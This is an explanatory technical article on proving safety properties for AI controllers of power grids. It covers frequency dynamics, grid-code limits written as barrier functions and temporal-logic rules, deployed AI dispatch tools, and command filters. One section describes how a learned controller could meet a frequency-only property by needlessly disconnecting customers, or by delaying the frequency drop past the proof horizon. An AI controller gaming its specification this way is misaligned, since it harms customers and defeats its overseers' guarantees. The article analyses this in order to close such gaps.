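# Formal safety properties for AI-controlled power grids: frequency bounds, command filtering and the limits of provable guarantees

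## How a grid holds its frequency and where an AI controller acts

A power grid carries alternating current at a frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and most of Asia, and 60 Hz in North America. Grid operators keep this frequency, the voltages and the loading of each line within set limits, because equipment disconnects or breaks outside them. People and fixed rules have long chosen the commands that do this, such as how much each plant produces and which lines are open. Software trained on data now chooses some of these commands. A formal safety property is a precise statement that the grid never crosses a given limit, for every starting state and every disturbance in a stated range. Proving such a property for a grid under AI control requires an equation for how the grid's state changes over time, and the equation for frequency is short.

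### Why frequency measures the balance of supply and demand

Steam, gas and hydro plants drive synchronous generators, machines whose rotors turn in step with the grid's alternating current. The wires store almost no energy, so when customers draw more power than the turbines feed in, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy. The rotors slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. Swissgrid (2026), the operator of the Swiss transmission grid, says its control room must keep generation and consumption balanced at all times, because only this balance keeps the frequency at 50 Hz.

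The swing equation puts a number on this. Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, write it for each generator separately: an inertia coefficient times the rate of change of frequency equals mechanical power in, minus electrical power out, minus a damping term. Add up all the machines and the flows between them cancel. Assume one common frequency, leave out the damping, and what remains for the whole grid is

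df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2HS)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, t is time in seconds and f0 is the nominal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand, so it is negative in a shortfall. S is the rated power of the system, and H, the inertia constant, is the kinetic energy of the rotating machines at nominal speed divided by S. H is measured in seconds and is how long the rotors alone could supply the rated power. The equation contains a factor of 2 because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing the rotors by 1% releases about 2% of their energy.

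If a 50 Hz grid with S = 30 GW and H = 4 s suddenly loses 1 GW of generation, its rate of change of frequency (RoCoF) is 50 × (−1) / (2 × 4 × 30), or about −0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz, or 1%, in 2.4 seconds. An energy calculation gives the same result. The rotors store 120 gigajoules, and a 1 GW shortfall draws 2.4 gigajoules, or 2% of that, in 2.4 seconds. Because kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, losing 2% of it slows the rotors by about 1%.

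The equation above describes the grid's average frequency, which is a simplification because frequency can differ between locations. Dall'Anese and colleagues reproduce measurements from a European generation outage in December 2004, when the frequencies in Switzerland and Greece oscillated against each other while both fell.

### The layers of control, from fastest to slowest

Inertia acts first, without any measurement or decision. The rotors give up energy, which slows the fall in frequency but does not stop it while the shortfall lasts.

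The primary response, or droop, acts within seconds. A governor on each participating turbine measures the local frequency and opens the valve in proportion to the drop. No signal passes between plants. Droop stops the fall but cannot restore the frequency, because the governors add power only while the frequency is low. The frequency therefore settles where the added power equals the shortfall, and Dall'Anese and colleagues give the offset as the imbalance divided by the sum of all droop and damping gains. Suppose the plants in the 30 GW example together add 4 GW for each hertz of drop. Losing 1 GW then leaves the grid at 49.75 Hz.

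Before it settles, the frequency falls below its settling value to a low point called the nadir, because a turbine takes seconds to respond fully to its governor. The nadir matters more for safety than the settling value, since a stable grid, one that returns to a steady operating point, can still pass through a frequency at which equipment disconnects.

Automatic generation control (AGC) brings the frequency back to nominal over tens of seconds to minutes. It is a central controller, one for each balancing area, and it has a second job. Every plant with droop responds to a loss, wherever the loss happened, so power flows between neighbouring areas drift from their agreed schedules. Each area's AGC computes an area control error:

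ACE = (deviation of net exports from schedule) + b × (frequency deviation)

where b is a positive constant that the area's operator selects. The controller accumulates this error over time and shares the resulting correction among the participating plants. Driving one combined number to zero restores both quantities, provided every area does it. The export deviations of all areas add up to zero, so if every ACE is zero the frequency deviation must be zero too, and then each area's exports are back on schedule. Dall'Anese and colleagues take about 100 seconds as a typical time constant for this loop, with new commands every few seconds.

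Dispatch and switching are slower still. Dispatch sets which plants run and at what output, to keep costs down and to restore the reserves that AGC has used. Switching opens and closes lines or rearranges the connections inside a substation. It leaves total supply and demand almost unchanged, so it has little effect on the swing equation, but it changes which lines carry the power and can relieve an overloaded line or create one. Control-room operators have traditionally decided both.

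Automatic load shedding is the last defence. When the frequency falls below a fixed threshold, relays disconnect blocks of customers within a fraction of a second. Grid operators set the thresholds low enough that the other layers should make load shedding unnecessary. The thresholds come from grid codes, the technical rules for everything connected to the grid.

### What inverters change

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which are software-controlled power electronics. They add no rotating mass locked to the grid's frequency. As they displace synchronous machines, H falls, and the same loss of generation makes the frequency drop faster. With H = 2 s instead of 4 s, the example grid's frequency starts falling at 0.42 Hz per second and is 0.5 Hz below nominal after 1.2 seconds.

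The table puts the example's numbers into the simplest turbine model that Dall'Anese and colleagues use, in which power follows the governor's signal with a single lag. It keeps the assumed droop of 4 GW per hertz and ignores damping and any limit on how much or how fast the plants can change their output.

| H | Lag of the responding plants | Initial RoCoF | Nadir | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
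| 4 s | 2 s | −0.21 Hz/s | 49.61 Hz after 3.3 s | 49.75 Hz |
| 4 s | 5 s | −0.21 Hz/s | 49.43 Hz after 4.6 s | 49.75 Hz |
| 2 s | 2 s | −0.42 Hz/s | 49.48 Hz after 2.1 s | 49.75 Hz |
| 2 s | 5 s | −0.42 Hz/s | 49.22 Hz after 3.1 s | 49.75 Hz |

All four cases settle at the same frequency, but their nadirs differ by almost 0.4 Hz. Less inertia lowers the nadir, and a faster response raises it. Replacing turbines with inverters reduces inertia, but inverters can also help raise the nadir because a battery inverter can change its output far faster than a steam turbine can.

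How an inverter responds to frequency depends on its software. A grid-following inverter measures the frequency that the rest of the grid produces and adjusts its power to match. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage waveform, much as a synchronous generator does, and can imitate inertia if a battery or another source supplies the energy. Both types have hard limits on current. Dall'Anese and colleagues note that inverters have been kept out of AGC and the slower layers because of their speed and because their operational behaviour is often unknown. Inverters appeal to designers of AI controllers because they are fast, already under software control, and not restricted to a fixed pattern of behaviour.

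### Where AI acts today

A learned policy could act in the fastest layers, where no person could review a command before it takes effect. A neural network inside an inverter could set power output from the local frequency, replacing the straight line of droop, or a learned policy could replace the rule AGC uses to share out its correction. Researchers develop and test such policies on simulated grids. None of the operators and utilities below reports one in service, and whether any runs on a live grid is an open question.

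The deployed system closest to frequency control is *Optimizer Autopilot*, run by the Swiss grid operator Swissgrid. It forecasts the imbalance between generation and consumption and activates the cheapest suitable reserve without waiting for an operator. It first uses the reserve that operators used to activate by hand, and keeps the automatic reserve, the European counterpart of AGC, for critical situations. In the hierarchy above, it works between AGC and dispatch. The tool began as decision support that control-room staff hardly used. It became fully automatic and entered operation between January and May 2025, though operators still check its results regularly. This account comes from Swissgrid and focuses on cost and workload.

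A pilot in Xinchang County, eastern China, gives software broader control. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a dispatch agent trained with reinforcement learning (trial and reward) responded to a surge of solar power on June 12, 2026. It ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of two 35 kV and three 10 kV lines, which ended a reverse flow of power. The agent thus carried out redispatch and switching on real equipment, though on a local distribution grid, where a mistake would affect far fewer people than on a transmission network.

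Larger plants are also adopting AI, though less has been published about who has the final say. Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) reports that the Yalong River hydropower company launched an AI platform in July 2026 to handle forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading for a 10 GW complex of hydro, wind and solar plants. The article's figures concern planning. Analysing river inflow and drawing up an operating plan now takes about ten minutes instead of one to two hours. But a wrong command that took a tenth of the complex (1 GW) offline would cause the disturbance shown in the table for the 30 GW example, because the swing equation includes only the size of the imbalance, whether it comes from a failed generator or a bad command.

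AI tools for switching on transmission grids mostly advise human operators. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that German congestion management cost €2.9 billion in 2024. Rerouting power by switching is cheaper than paying plants to change their output, and operational planners at two European transmission operators are testing the paper's evolutionary search method. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, already has a tool in its control room that recommends switching actions for the same day or the day ahead, as Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a work from Delft, classes it and similar tools as assistance. A review by NESO, Britain's system operator, found partially developed and operational tools of this kind at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States,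 and judged the technology to be at an early stage. Not all of these tools use machine learning. NESO is itself developing a new dispatch optimiser with machine-learning forecasts, which Woodhouse (2026) presents as an enhancement of the control room's tools.

Control rooms also use language models, mainly to read incoming information and check orders. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), covers the first year of the Lingxi model at the Shenzhen utility. Lingxi cuts the alarms a distribution dispatcher must watch from about 750 a day to fewer than 50, and it reviews a switching order in seconds, a task that took a person half an hour. It is also part of the scheme that automatically restores 10 kV equipment after a fault, in 1.5 minutes on average. Even reviewing orders affects safety, because an order the model wrongly approves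 may reach the breakers.

In the United States, the publicly documented uses of AI in grid operations are forecasting, inspection and advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes real-time machine learning as a source of recommendations to operators. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports that wider use is held back because nobody can audit the outputs. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. The public record may well be incomplete. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on September 17, 2026, New York's regulator gave the state's utilities 60 days to submit an inventory of every AI system in their operations.

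Agents that would run a whole control room remain proposals. 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, describes a framework from South China University of Technology that would confine a language-model agent's output to a set of safe actions, test each action against equipment limits and the loss of any single component, and let a person take over. Its designers note that a general language model has no built-in knowledge of grid security limits, so something outside the model has to impose them.

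### Controller, command filter, grid

The same arrangement suits every AI controller above, whatever layer it works in. The controller reads measurements and issues a nominal command, such as a power output for a battery, a new schedule for a plant or an order to open a line. A command filter, which many papers call a safety filter, stands between the controller and the equipment. It passes the command if the command is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. The filter checks safety using the same kind of measurements and a model of the grid, which for frequency is usually some version of the swing equation. The grid then responds to the filtered command and to any disturbance.

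A proof about the filter holds for any AI controller, as long as every command goes through the filter. The controller can be a neural network that nobody can interpret, and a later software update can replace it without invalidating the proof. The proof does depend on the filter having an accurate model, accurate measurements and enough power at its disposal.

Protection relays operate outside this chain. Each one measures current, voltage or frequency at its own location and opens a breaker when the reading crosses a threshold, and neither the controller nor the filter can override it. These relays include the load-shedding relays and those that disconnect a generator to prevent damage to it. Relays still act if the filter fails, but they can also make the filter's task harder. Tripping a generator at low frequency increases the power shortfall, so any guarantee for the filtered grid has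 to count such trips among the disturbances or keep the frequency away from the thresholds that cause them.

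## Writing the limits as formal properties

Grid codes give their limits in tables and sentences written for engineers. A proof needs the same limits as inequalities over the grid's state, with the starting conditions and disturbances stated explicitly. Translating them takes care, because a rule that is clear to an experienced operator can have several precise interpretations.

### The limits in force

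European rules set several nested frequency limits, some with a time attached. The EU's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation (as adopted, on EUR-Lex) sets them separately for each synchronous area, a region whose machines all turn in step. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) sets the frequencies at which automatic load shedding starts and ends. The British load-shedding figures in the table come from that regulation's text as it stood at the end of 2020.

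| Limit | Continental Europe | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | 49.95–50.05 Hz | 49.8–50.2 Hz |
| Primary reserve fully active | at ±0.2 Hz, within 30 s | at ±0.5 Hz, within 10 s |
| Largest lasting deviation | ±0.2 Hz | ±0.5 Hz |
| Largest momentary deviation | ±0.8 Hz | ±0.8 Hz |
| Time to return to within ±0.5 Hz | no rule | 1 minute |
| Load shedding starts | 49.0 Hz, 5% of load | 48.8 Hz, 5% of load |
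| Last mandatory stage | 48.0 Hz, 45% in total | 48.0 Hz, 50% in total |

As the frequency falls on the continental grid, plants that hold primary reserve raise their output until the reserve is fully used at 49.8 Hz. The permitted range ends at 49.2 Hz, and at 49.0 Hz relays disconnect the first customers. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016), the European Commission's code for connecting demand, requires equipment to be able to run indefinitely between 49.0 and 51.0 Hz, and for at least 30 minutes between 47.5 and 48.5 Hz.

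The British sequence extends to lower frequencies, as Bell (2026) explains in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*. Load shedding has eight stages, beginning at 48.8 Hz. Between 47.5 and 47.0 Hz, generators must stay connected for only 20 seconds, and below 47 Hz they may disconnect. If they do, Bell thinks system collapse is likely to be inevitable.

The Texas grid runs at 60 Hz. According to ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024), the state's load-shedding scheme went from three stages to five in March 2024, with each stage disconnecting another 5% of load. One stage acts at 59.1 Hz, which is 1.5% below nominal, equivalent to 49.25 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. The relays must wait at least 0.1 seconds before tripping.

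None of these tables contains a limit on RoCoF. RoCoF matters because loss-of-mains relays disconnect small generators when a fast change of frequency suggests that the local network has separated from the main grid. Bell found significant uncertainty about how much of Britain's small-scale generation uses each relay setting, so a designer has no single threshold to copy into a property.

The EU guideline gives voltage ranges in per unit, as fractions of the nominal value. At 300 to 400 kV the range is 0.90 to 1.05 in both continental Europe and Great Britain. Between 110 and 300 kV the upper end is higher, at 1.118 in continental Europe and 1.10 in Great Britain.

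### From a rule to an inequality

One British rule will serve as the example. NESO's policy, approved in Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), a ruling by the British energy regulator, is to keep the frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after the loss of any single unit in the balancing market, such as a generator or an interconnector. As a formal property it reads:

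for every x(0) in X0, every w in W and every t from 0 to T: h(x(t)) ≥ 0

Here x(t) is the state of the grid at time t. In the simple turbine model it consists of the frequency and the output of the responding plants. X0 is the set of starting states, w is a disturbance over time, W is the disturbance class and T is the time horizon. The barrier function h turns the limit into a number:

h(x) = (f − 49.2)(50.5 − f)

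The product is positive inside the band, zero at either edge and negative outside. At 50 Hz it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and at 49.1 Hz it is −0.14. If the band extends equally far, by Δ, on each side of the nominal frequency f0, the same product simplifies to Δ² − (f − f0)². Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use this form, with one function for each generator. Their function for voltage is again a product:

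h(x) = (v − v_min)(v_max − v)

Each bus, a point where lines, generators or loads connect, has a function h(V) = (V − V_min)(V_max − V) that is at least zero when its voltage V is within limits. With limits of 0.90 and 1.05 per unit, h equals 0.005 at the nominal voltage of 1. The safe set contains the states in which h is at least zero at every bus.

Voltage is harder to handle than frequency. The rotors keep frequency from jumping, but in the usual grid models voltage takes whatever value balances the power flows at that instant, so opening a line can change it at once. As Albustami and colleagues point out, earlier work on safe control mostly uses reduced models that eliminate the power-flow equations. This also removes the bus voltages, so voltage properties can't be stated in those models.

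A RoCoF limit r would have the barrier function r² − (df/dt)², but a filter cannot always enforce it. In the 30 GW example with H = 2 s, losing 1 GW makes the frequency fall at 0.42 Hz per second before any controller has measured anything. If r is 0.4 Hz per second, no filter can satisfy the property. The designer can raise the inertia, reduce the largest possible loss, or apply the limit to the average RoCoF over the time a relay takes to measure it, because a fast battery can still affect that average.

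### What each quantifier contributes

The weakest case in the earlier table, with H = 2 s and a 5-second lag, shows what the property no longer covers when each "for every" is removed. After a 1 GW loss, that grid's frequency falls from 50 Hz to 49.22 Hz, which is 0.02 Hz above the 49.2 Hz limit.

Grids are seldom at exactly 50 Hz when something fails. NESO's studies start from 49.85 Hz, and Bell reports that the British frequency was above this level 99.4% of the time between January and November 2025. If the example grid is in balance at 49.85 Hz when it loses 1 GW, the curve shifts down by 0.15 Hz and the nadir is 49.07 Hz. A simulation that starts only from 50 Hz would not show this violation.

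The starting set X0 cannot be the whole safe set either. A grid at 49.25 Hz is inside the band, but if its frequency is falling at 0.42 Hz per second, it will cross the limit in 0.12 seconds. X0 therefore has to restrict combinations of frequency, rate of change and available reserve. A set is forward invariant if the grid can never leave it after starting there, and a proof of forward invariance covers all future time.

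The disturbance class W matters just as much. In this linear model the depth of the dip is proportional to the loss, so from 50 Hz the grid tolerates a loss of up to about 1.02 GW. A loss of 1.1 GW takes it to 49.14 Hz. Albustami and colleagues describe current practice as an operator picking a handful of scenarios, simulating them and inspecting the curves. Such tests can show only that the chosen losses are harmless. But W cannot include every disturbance, because any finite reserve fails against a large enough loss. Bell calls it impossible to guarantee that no disturbance will ever interrupt supply.

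The easiest mistake is to leave out "every t" and check only the end state. After a 1.1 GW loss, the frequency ends at 49.73 Hz, which passes even though it fell below the 49.2 Hz limit at 2.3 s. Checking every moment up to T = 2 s also gives a pass, because the frequency is still 49.26 Hz at that point.

The property above also assumes the equations are fixed, although inertia changes with the mix of plants running. Ofgem's decision lets NESO lower Britain's minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (equivalent to gigajoules). The example grid with H = 4 s stores 120 gigajoules. If it stored 102, its frequency would initially fall at 0.25 Hz per second after a 1 GW loss, instead of 0.21. A proof for the higher inertia does not cover the lower value, so the specification must also require the property to hold for every inertia down to the permitted minimum.

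### Why stability is a different property

A stability proof cannot replace these properties. The example model is linear and puts no limit on reserves, so if it is stable after a small loss, it is stable after a loss of any size. After the 1.1 GW loss, its frequency settles at 49.73 Hz, as a stability proof would imply, but first spends about a second and a half below 49.2 Hz.

The safety property can also hold while the grid oscillates. Suppose a badly tuned controller makes the frequency swing between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz every ten seconds, forever. The grid never leaves the band, so h stays positive and the property holds. But turbine valves never stop moving, and the power on the lines swings with the frequency. As Bell quotes it, Britain's security standard for planning and operating the transmission grid requires the operator to prevent unacceptable frequency conditions and, under separate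 headings, system instability and certain oscillations.

Some controllers, such as an earlier distributed design described by Albustami and colleagues, have been proven both to make the safe frequency band forward invariant and to bring the grid to a steady point. If that point lies inside the band, a grid that starts outside must enter the band after a finite time, and forward invariance then keeps it there.

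### Rules with a time limit

A fixed band cannot express a rule such as "if frequency falls below 49.5 Hz, it is back above within 60 seconds". Temporal logic can. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and two of them are enough here: G means "at every time", and F[0,60] means "at some time within the next 60 seconds". The rule becomes:

G( f < 49.5 → F[0,60] f ≥ 49.5 )

After the 1 GW loss, with H = 2 s and a 5-second lag, the example grid is below 49.5 Hz for 3.8 seconds, well within the 60 seconds the rule allows. Checking the rule up to time T requires a trajectory that runs to T + 60 seconds, because a dip just before T has a minute to recover.

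The formula is more lenient than it looks. A frequency that touches 49.5 Hz for an instant every 59 seconds and spends the rest of the time below it complies indefinitely. Most engineers would want the recovery to last:

G( f < 49.5 → F[0,60] G[0,300] f ≥ 49.5 )

Within a minute, the frequency must now begin a stretch of at least five minutes above 49.5 Hz. The five-minute minimum is invented for this example. The British table, *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*, gives one minute for recovery to within 0.5 Hz and 15 minutes for recovery to within 0.2 Hz, but no minimum duration.

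Even the one-minute rule has an uncertain status. Ofgem calls it a statutory requirement. Four months earlier, Bell had read the security standard together with NESO's proposed policy and found no explicit requirement to be back at 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds. He did find it in operational practice, which he traced to an undated document with no named author. A proof needs a definite formula, so a specification must either include the time limit or omit it, and including it is the cautious choice.

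A timed rule can also be written as an ordinary barrier function if the state includes a clock. Let c be the number of seconds since the frequency fell below 49.5 Hz, with c reset to zero when the frequency returns. The rule is then h = 60 − c ≥ 0. This lets methods that only handle sets of states work with the rule, but it enlarges the state and adds a variable that jumps when it resets.

Timing can relax a limit as well. Since the Texas relays wait at least 0.1 seconds, a grid avoids the 59.1 Hz stage if it never spends that long at or below the threshold:

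G F[0,0.1] f > 59.1

This permits a very short dip that the plain inequality f > 59.1 would forbid, and it more closely describes what everyone wants to avoid, which is the relay tripping. But a designer who relies on it has to trust every relay's timer.

### Average frequency and local frequency

All the formulas so far use a single frequency, f, for the whole grid. NESO's risk studies make the same simplification. Bell learned from NESO staff that the studies use a "single bus" model, which calculates one average frequency for all of Britain. But relays act on local frequency, so the same event can trip load-shedding relays in one region and not in another.

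Suppose a remote area with a tenth of the grid's inertia falls to 48.75 Hz while the rest is at 49.3 Hz. The inertia-weighted average is about 49.25 Hz, so a property about the average holds even though customers in the remote area are already losing power. Albustami and colleagues require every generator's speed to stay in the band, which is closer to what the relays measure. This still leaves out substations with no generator nearby, where a relay may measure a slightly different frequency.

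Bell considers the average model quick to run and useful for comparing options, provided that conservative settings compensate for the local effects it omits. In a formal property, the simplest such setting is a tighter limit. Bell suggests looking at 49.0 Hz as well as 48.8 Hz, to leave a margin for variation in measurements and relays. The size of the margin depends on the real grid and cannot be derived from the formula. Determining it also requires measurements from many places. Bell understands that England and Wales have very few of the synchronised devices that provide them, although NESO has access to about 40 sensors of another type across Britain.

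### Meeting the limit by unwanted means

If the example grid loses 1 GW of generation and a controller immediately disconnects 1 GW of customers, supply equals demand again, the frequency barely moves and the property holds. h does not account for the disconnected customers. A learned controller that only has to keep the frequency in its band could well find this solution, since disconnecting customers is fast and always works, and a command filter that checks only frequency would allow it.

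The British security standard closes this gap with a separate limit on lost supply. Bell gives the limit as 1,500 MW after a fault on a double-circuit line, for example. If L is the demand in MW that the controller has disconnected, the extra barrier function is 1,500 − L. With that function alone, a controller could still disconnect the full 1,500 MW for a minor disturbance. Making disconnection a last resort would require a further rule, such as allowing L to rise above zero only once the frequency has fallen to 48.8 Hz.

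Disconnecting customers may reduce the shortfall by less than expected, because relays disconnect whole sections of the distribution network, including their rooftop solar panels and small generators. If a section uses 60 MW and produces 25 MW, cutting it off reduces the shortfall by only 35 MW. Bell questions whether Britain's scheme, as now configured, would still stop a collapse on a grid with low inertia and a lot of such generation.

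A controller can also satisfy a finite-horizon property by delaying the fall in frequency until after T. A group of batteries with 1 GW of power and 17 MWh of charge can cover the whole 1 GW loss for about a minute, so the property holds if T is 60 seconds. Once the batteries are empty, the frequency starts to fall as if the loss had just happened. In a grid with a single control area, droop and AGC will not have brought in other plants by then, because the batteries removed the frequency deviation that triggers them. To rule this out, the specification can require the state at time T to lie in X0 again, with enough charge left to cope with the next loss.

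### Limits that conflict

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. Suppose a battery sits behind a line that already carries its full continuous rating, and a generator elsewhere on the grid fails. Discharging the battery would support the frequency but overload the line, and without the discharge the frequency would fall too far. This conflict arises even though each limit is reasonable and the grid is inside the safe set when the generator fails.

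The conflict often comes from writing a timed limit as a permanent one. Lines heat up slowly, so operators can accept a flow above the continuous rating if it is within the line's 20-minute rating and they bring it down in time, as Bell describes. If the line's rule includes F[0,20 min], the battery can discharge at once and the operator has 20 minutes to rearrange the flows.

If the conflict remains, the designer must decide in advance which limit to relax. Albustami and colleagues let their filter violate a barrier condition by a bounded amount when there is no alternative, and they calculate how much this enlarges the region containing the state. They can prove that the grid stays in this larger region, so someone has to check that equipment tolerates it.

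### Which losses the property covers

NESO's policy secures the grid against the loss of single units. NESO does not buy extra reserves for two other classes of event: network faults that also trip small generators, and near-simultaneous losses of two units. A combination of such losses cut off over a million customers in August 2019. According to Ofgem, NESO calculated that securing against every event in both classes would double its spending on Dynamic Containment, its fast reserve against low frequency, and would need far more capacity than the market has. In many of these events, the frequency would stay within limits without extra reserves. NESO estimates that with 200 MW more of Dynamic Containment, the frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 23 years.

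Bell could not confirm that estimate from what NESO had published. Ofgem first refused the policy, then approved it in May 2026 after NESO supplied more evidence about its assumptions. For a formal property, the estimate matters as much as the proof, because the proof covers only events inside W and the probability of an event outside W determines how often the guarantee will not apply.

The official texts do not clearly define W. The security standard lists the faults for which the frequency must stay acceptable, including faults on double-circuit lines, but another paragraph refers the operator to NESO's own risk report for the list of events. Bell finds the wording unclear on whether the report adds to the standard's list or replaces it.

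W also depends on the state of the grid. A large loss causes a high RoCoF, which can trip small generators and make the loss larger. In the example with H = 2 s, the limit on the loss, starting from 50 Hz, was 1.02 GW. If the loss of a 1 GW plant trips another 50 MW of small generators at once, the nadir is 49.18 Hz and the property fails. NESO counts these extra trips as part of the loss. The alternative is to put the relays into the model, which requires knowing their settings.

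Mathematical assumptions can also narrow W. Albustami and colleagues assume that disturbances change continuously and at a bounded rate, which suits drifting load and errors in a solar forecast. This excludes the instantaneous loss of a generator, which is a jump, so a designer who wants to cover one has to model it as a very steep ramp. Widening W to include load swings that no real grid could produce may make it impossible to prove any guarantee.

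## How a command filter keeps frequency inside its limits

A safety property covers the whole future path of the frequency, but a filter has to check each command using only the present state of the grid. The test it applies must guarantee that, if every command passes, the frequency stays within its limit for all time. Control engineers get such a test by limiting how fast the barrier function may fall.

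### The barrier condition

Take the 30 GW grid with H = 4 s and set a lower limit of 49.5 Hz. If Δf is the deviation from 50 Hz, the barrier function for this limit is

h = Δf + 0.5

It equals 0.5 at the nominal frequency and zero at the limit. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

where a is a positive number, in units of one per second, that the designer chooses. With a = 0.5, the frequency may fall at up to 0.25 Hz per second when it is at 50 Hz, at 0.1 Hz per second when it is at 49.7 Hz, and not at all when it reaches 49.5 Hz.

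The proof that this keeps the safe set forward invariant takes a few lines. Multiply h by e^(at). The derivative of the product is e^(at)·(dh/dt + a·h), and the condition keeps the bracket at or above zero. The product therefore never decreases, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at)

If h starts at or above zero, it never falls below zero. The same inequality also brings frequency back towards the limit if it starts outside. At 49.4 Hz, for example, h is −0.1, and the lower bound on h rises towards zero, so the violation at least halves every 1.4 seconds.

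The condition is stricter than invariance requires. *Distributed Transient Frequency Control for Power Networks with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (Zhang and Cortés, 2018) starts from Nagumo's theorem, under which a set with a regular boundary is invariant if and only if the system never moves outward at the boundary. A filter could meet this requirement by doing nothing until the frequency reached 49.5 Hz and then adding the whole missing gigawatt at once. Zhang and Cortés reject that design because the command would be discontinuous. The term −a·h makes the filter act gradually as the margin shrinks.

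### Finding the nearest allowed command

To turn the condition into a limit on commands, put the swing equation into it. Let u be the power in GW that a fast battery feeds into the grid, negative when it charges, and let d be the shortfall that other plants have not covered. For this grid,

dh/dt = 0.208 × (u − d)

and the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ d − 4.8·a·(Δf + 0.5)

Suppose the grid loses 1 GW, nothing else responds, and a = 0.5. At 50 Hz the smallest allowed u is −0.2 GW, so the battery could still charge at up to 0.2 GW. The bound reaches zero at Δf = −0.083 Hz, 0.4 seconds after the loss. Below that frequency, the filter raises a command of zero to a positive one. At Δf = −0.3 Hz the battery must supply at least 0.52 GW, and at −0.5 Hz the full 1 GW.

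The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, many times a second:

minimise (u − u_nom)²
subject to u ≥ d − 4.8·a·(Δf + 0.5) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u_nom is the nominal command, and u_min and u_max are the battery's power limits. This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. With one battery and one limit, the solution is obvious. If the controller commands a discharge of 0.7 GW at −0.3 Hz, the filter passes the command unchanged. If the controller commands a charge of 0.4 GW at the same frequency deviation, the filter replaces it with a discharge of 0.52 GW.

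With several devices, the program also has to divide the correction among them. Suppose two batteries receive nominal commands of 0.1 and 0.2 GW when the grid needs 0.52 GW in total. The total squared change is smallest when each battery contributes half of the missing 0.22 GW, so the filtered commands are 0.21 and 0.31 GW. A designer who wants one battery to contribute less to the correction can put a larger weight on its term.

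An upper limit of 50.5 Hz adds another linear constraint. At a deviation of −0.3 Hz, still with the 1 GW loss, commands must now lie between 0.52 and 2.92 GW. The allowed range is always 2.4 GW wide in this example, so the two frequency limits never conflict. But a real battery may be too small to reach that range, as the next section discusses.

All of this requires the value of d, which the filter can calculate without identifying the failed plant. The rate of change of frequency gives the present imbalance, and adding the battery's output gives d. If the frequency is falling at 0.1 Hz per second while the battery supplies 0.52 GW, the grid is still 0.48 GW short, so d is 1 GW. The calculation uses the inertia constant H, so d will be wrong if H is.

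### Early action or late action

Increasing a lets the frequency approach the limit faster and delays the filter's action. The table gives the smallest discharge the filter accepts after the 1 GW loss, assuming no other plant responds.

| Δf | a = 0.5 per second | a = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 Hz | 0.04 GW | none |
| −0.2 Hz | 0.28 GW | none |
| −0.3 Hz | 0.52 GW | none |
| −0.4 Hz | 0.76 GW | 0.04 GW |
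| −0.45 Hz | 0.88 GW | 0.52 GW |
| −0.5 Hz | 1 GW | 1 GW |

With a = 2, the filter does not act until the frequency deviation reaches −0.396 Hz, 1.9 seconds after the loss, and then has to raise the battery's output at 2 GW per second. With a = 0.5, it acts after 0.4 seconds and raises the output at 0.5 GW per second. In both cases, the frequency falls towards 49.5 Hz, the battery ends up replacing all the lost power, and the rotors release 2.4 gigajoules.

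The choice has more effect once other plants respond. The turbines from the earlier example have a droop of 4 GW per hertz and a lag of 5 seconds. With these turbines but no filter, the nadir was 49.43 Hz, below the limit used here.

| | a = 0.5 per second | a = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Filter first acts | after 0.4 s, at 49.91 Hz | after 2.4 s, at 49.56 Hz |
| Initial rise in battery output | 0.42 GW/s | 0.95 GW/s |
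| Highest battery output | 0.30 GW | 0.27 GW |
| Energy from the battery | 0.92 GJ | 0.40 GJ |
| Nadir | 49.53 Hz | 49.50 Hz |

Both settings keep the frequency within the limit, but the early filter uses more than twice the energy. It holds the frequency up, which weakens the signal that makes the turbines open their valves, so the battery does work that the turbines would have done a little later. The early filter is "gentle" only in the sense that it changes the battery's output slowly.

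Zhang and Cortés found the same pattern in simulation. Their design parameter γ has a similar role to a, but the values aren't interchangeable because their condition also divides by the distance from a threshold at which control begins. With γ = 0.1, the frequency stayed well away from the limit but the controller used a larger input, which they call overprotection. With γ = 10, the input changed abruptly about nine seconds into the run. In the extreme case, where the controller acted only on the boundary, a small error oscillating at 100 Hz in the measured frequency made the command fluctuate rapidly. With the same error, γ = 2 gave a smooth command.

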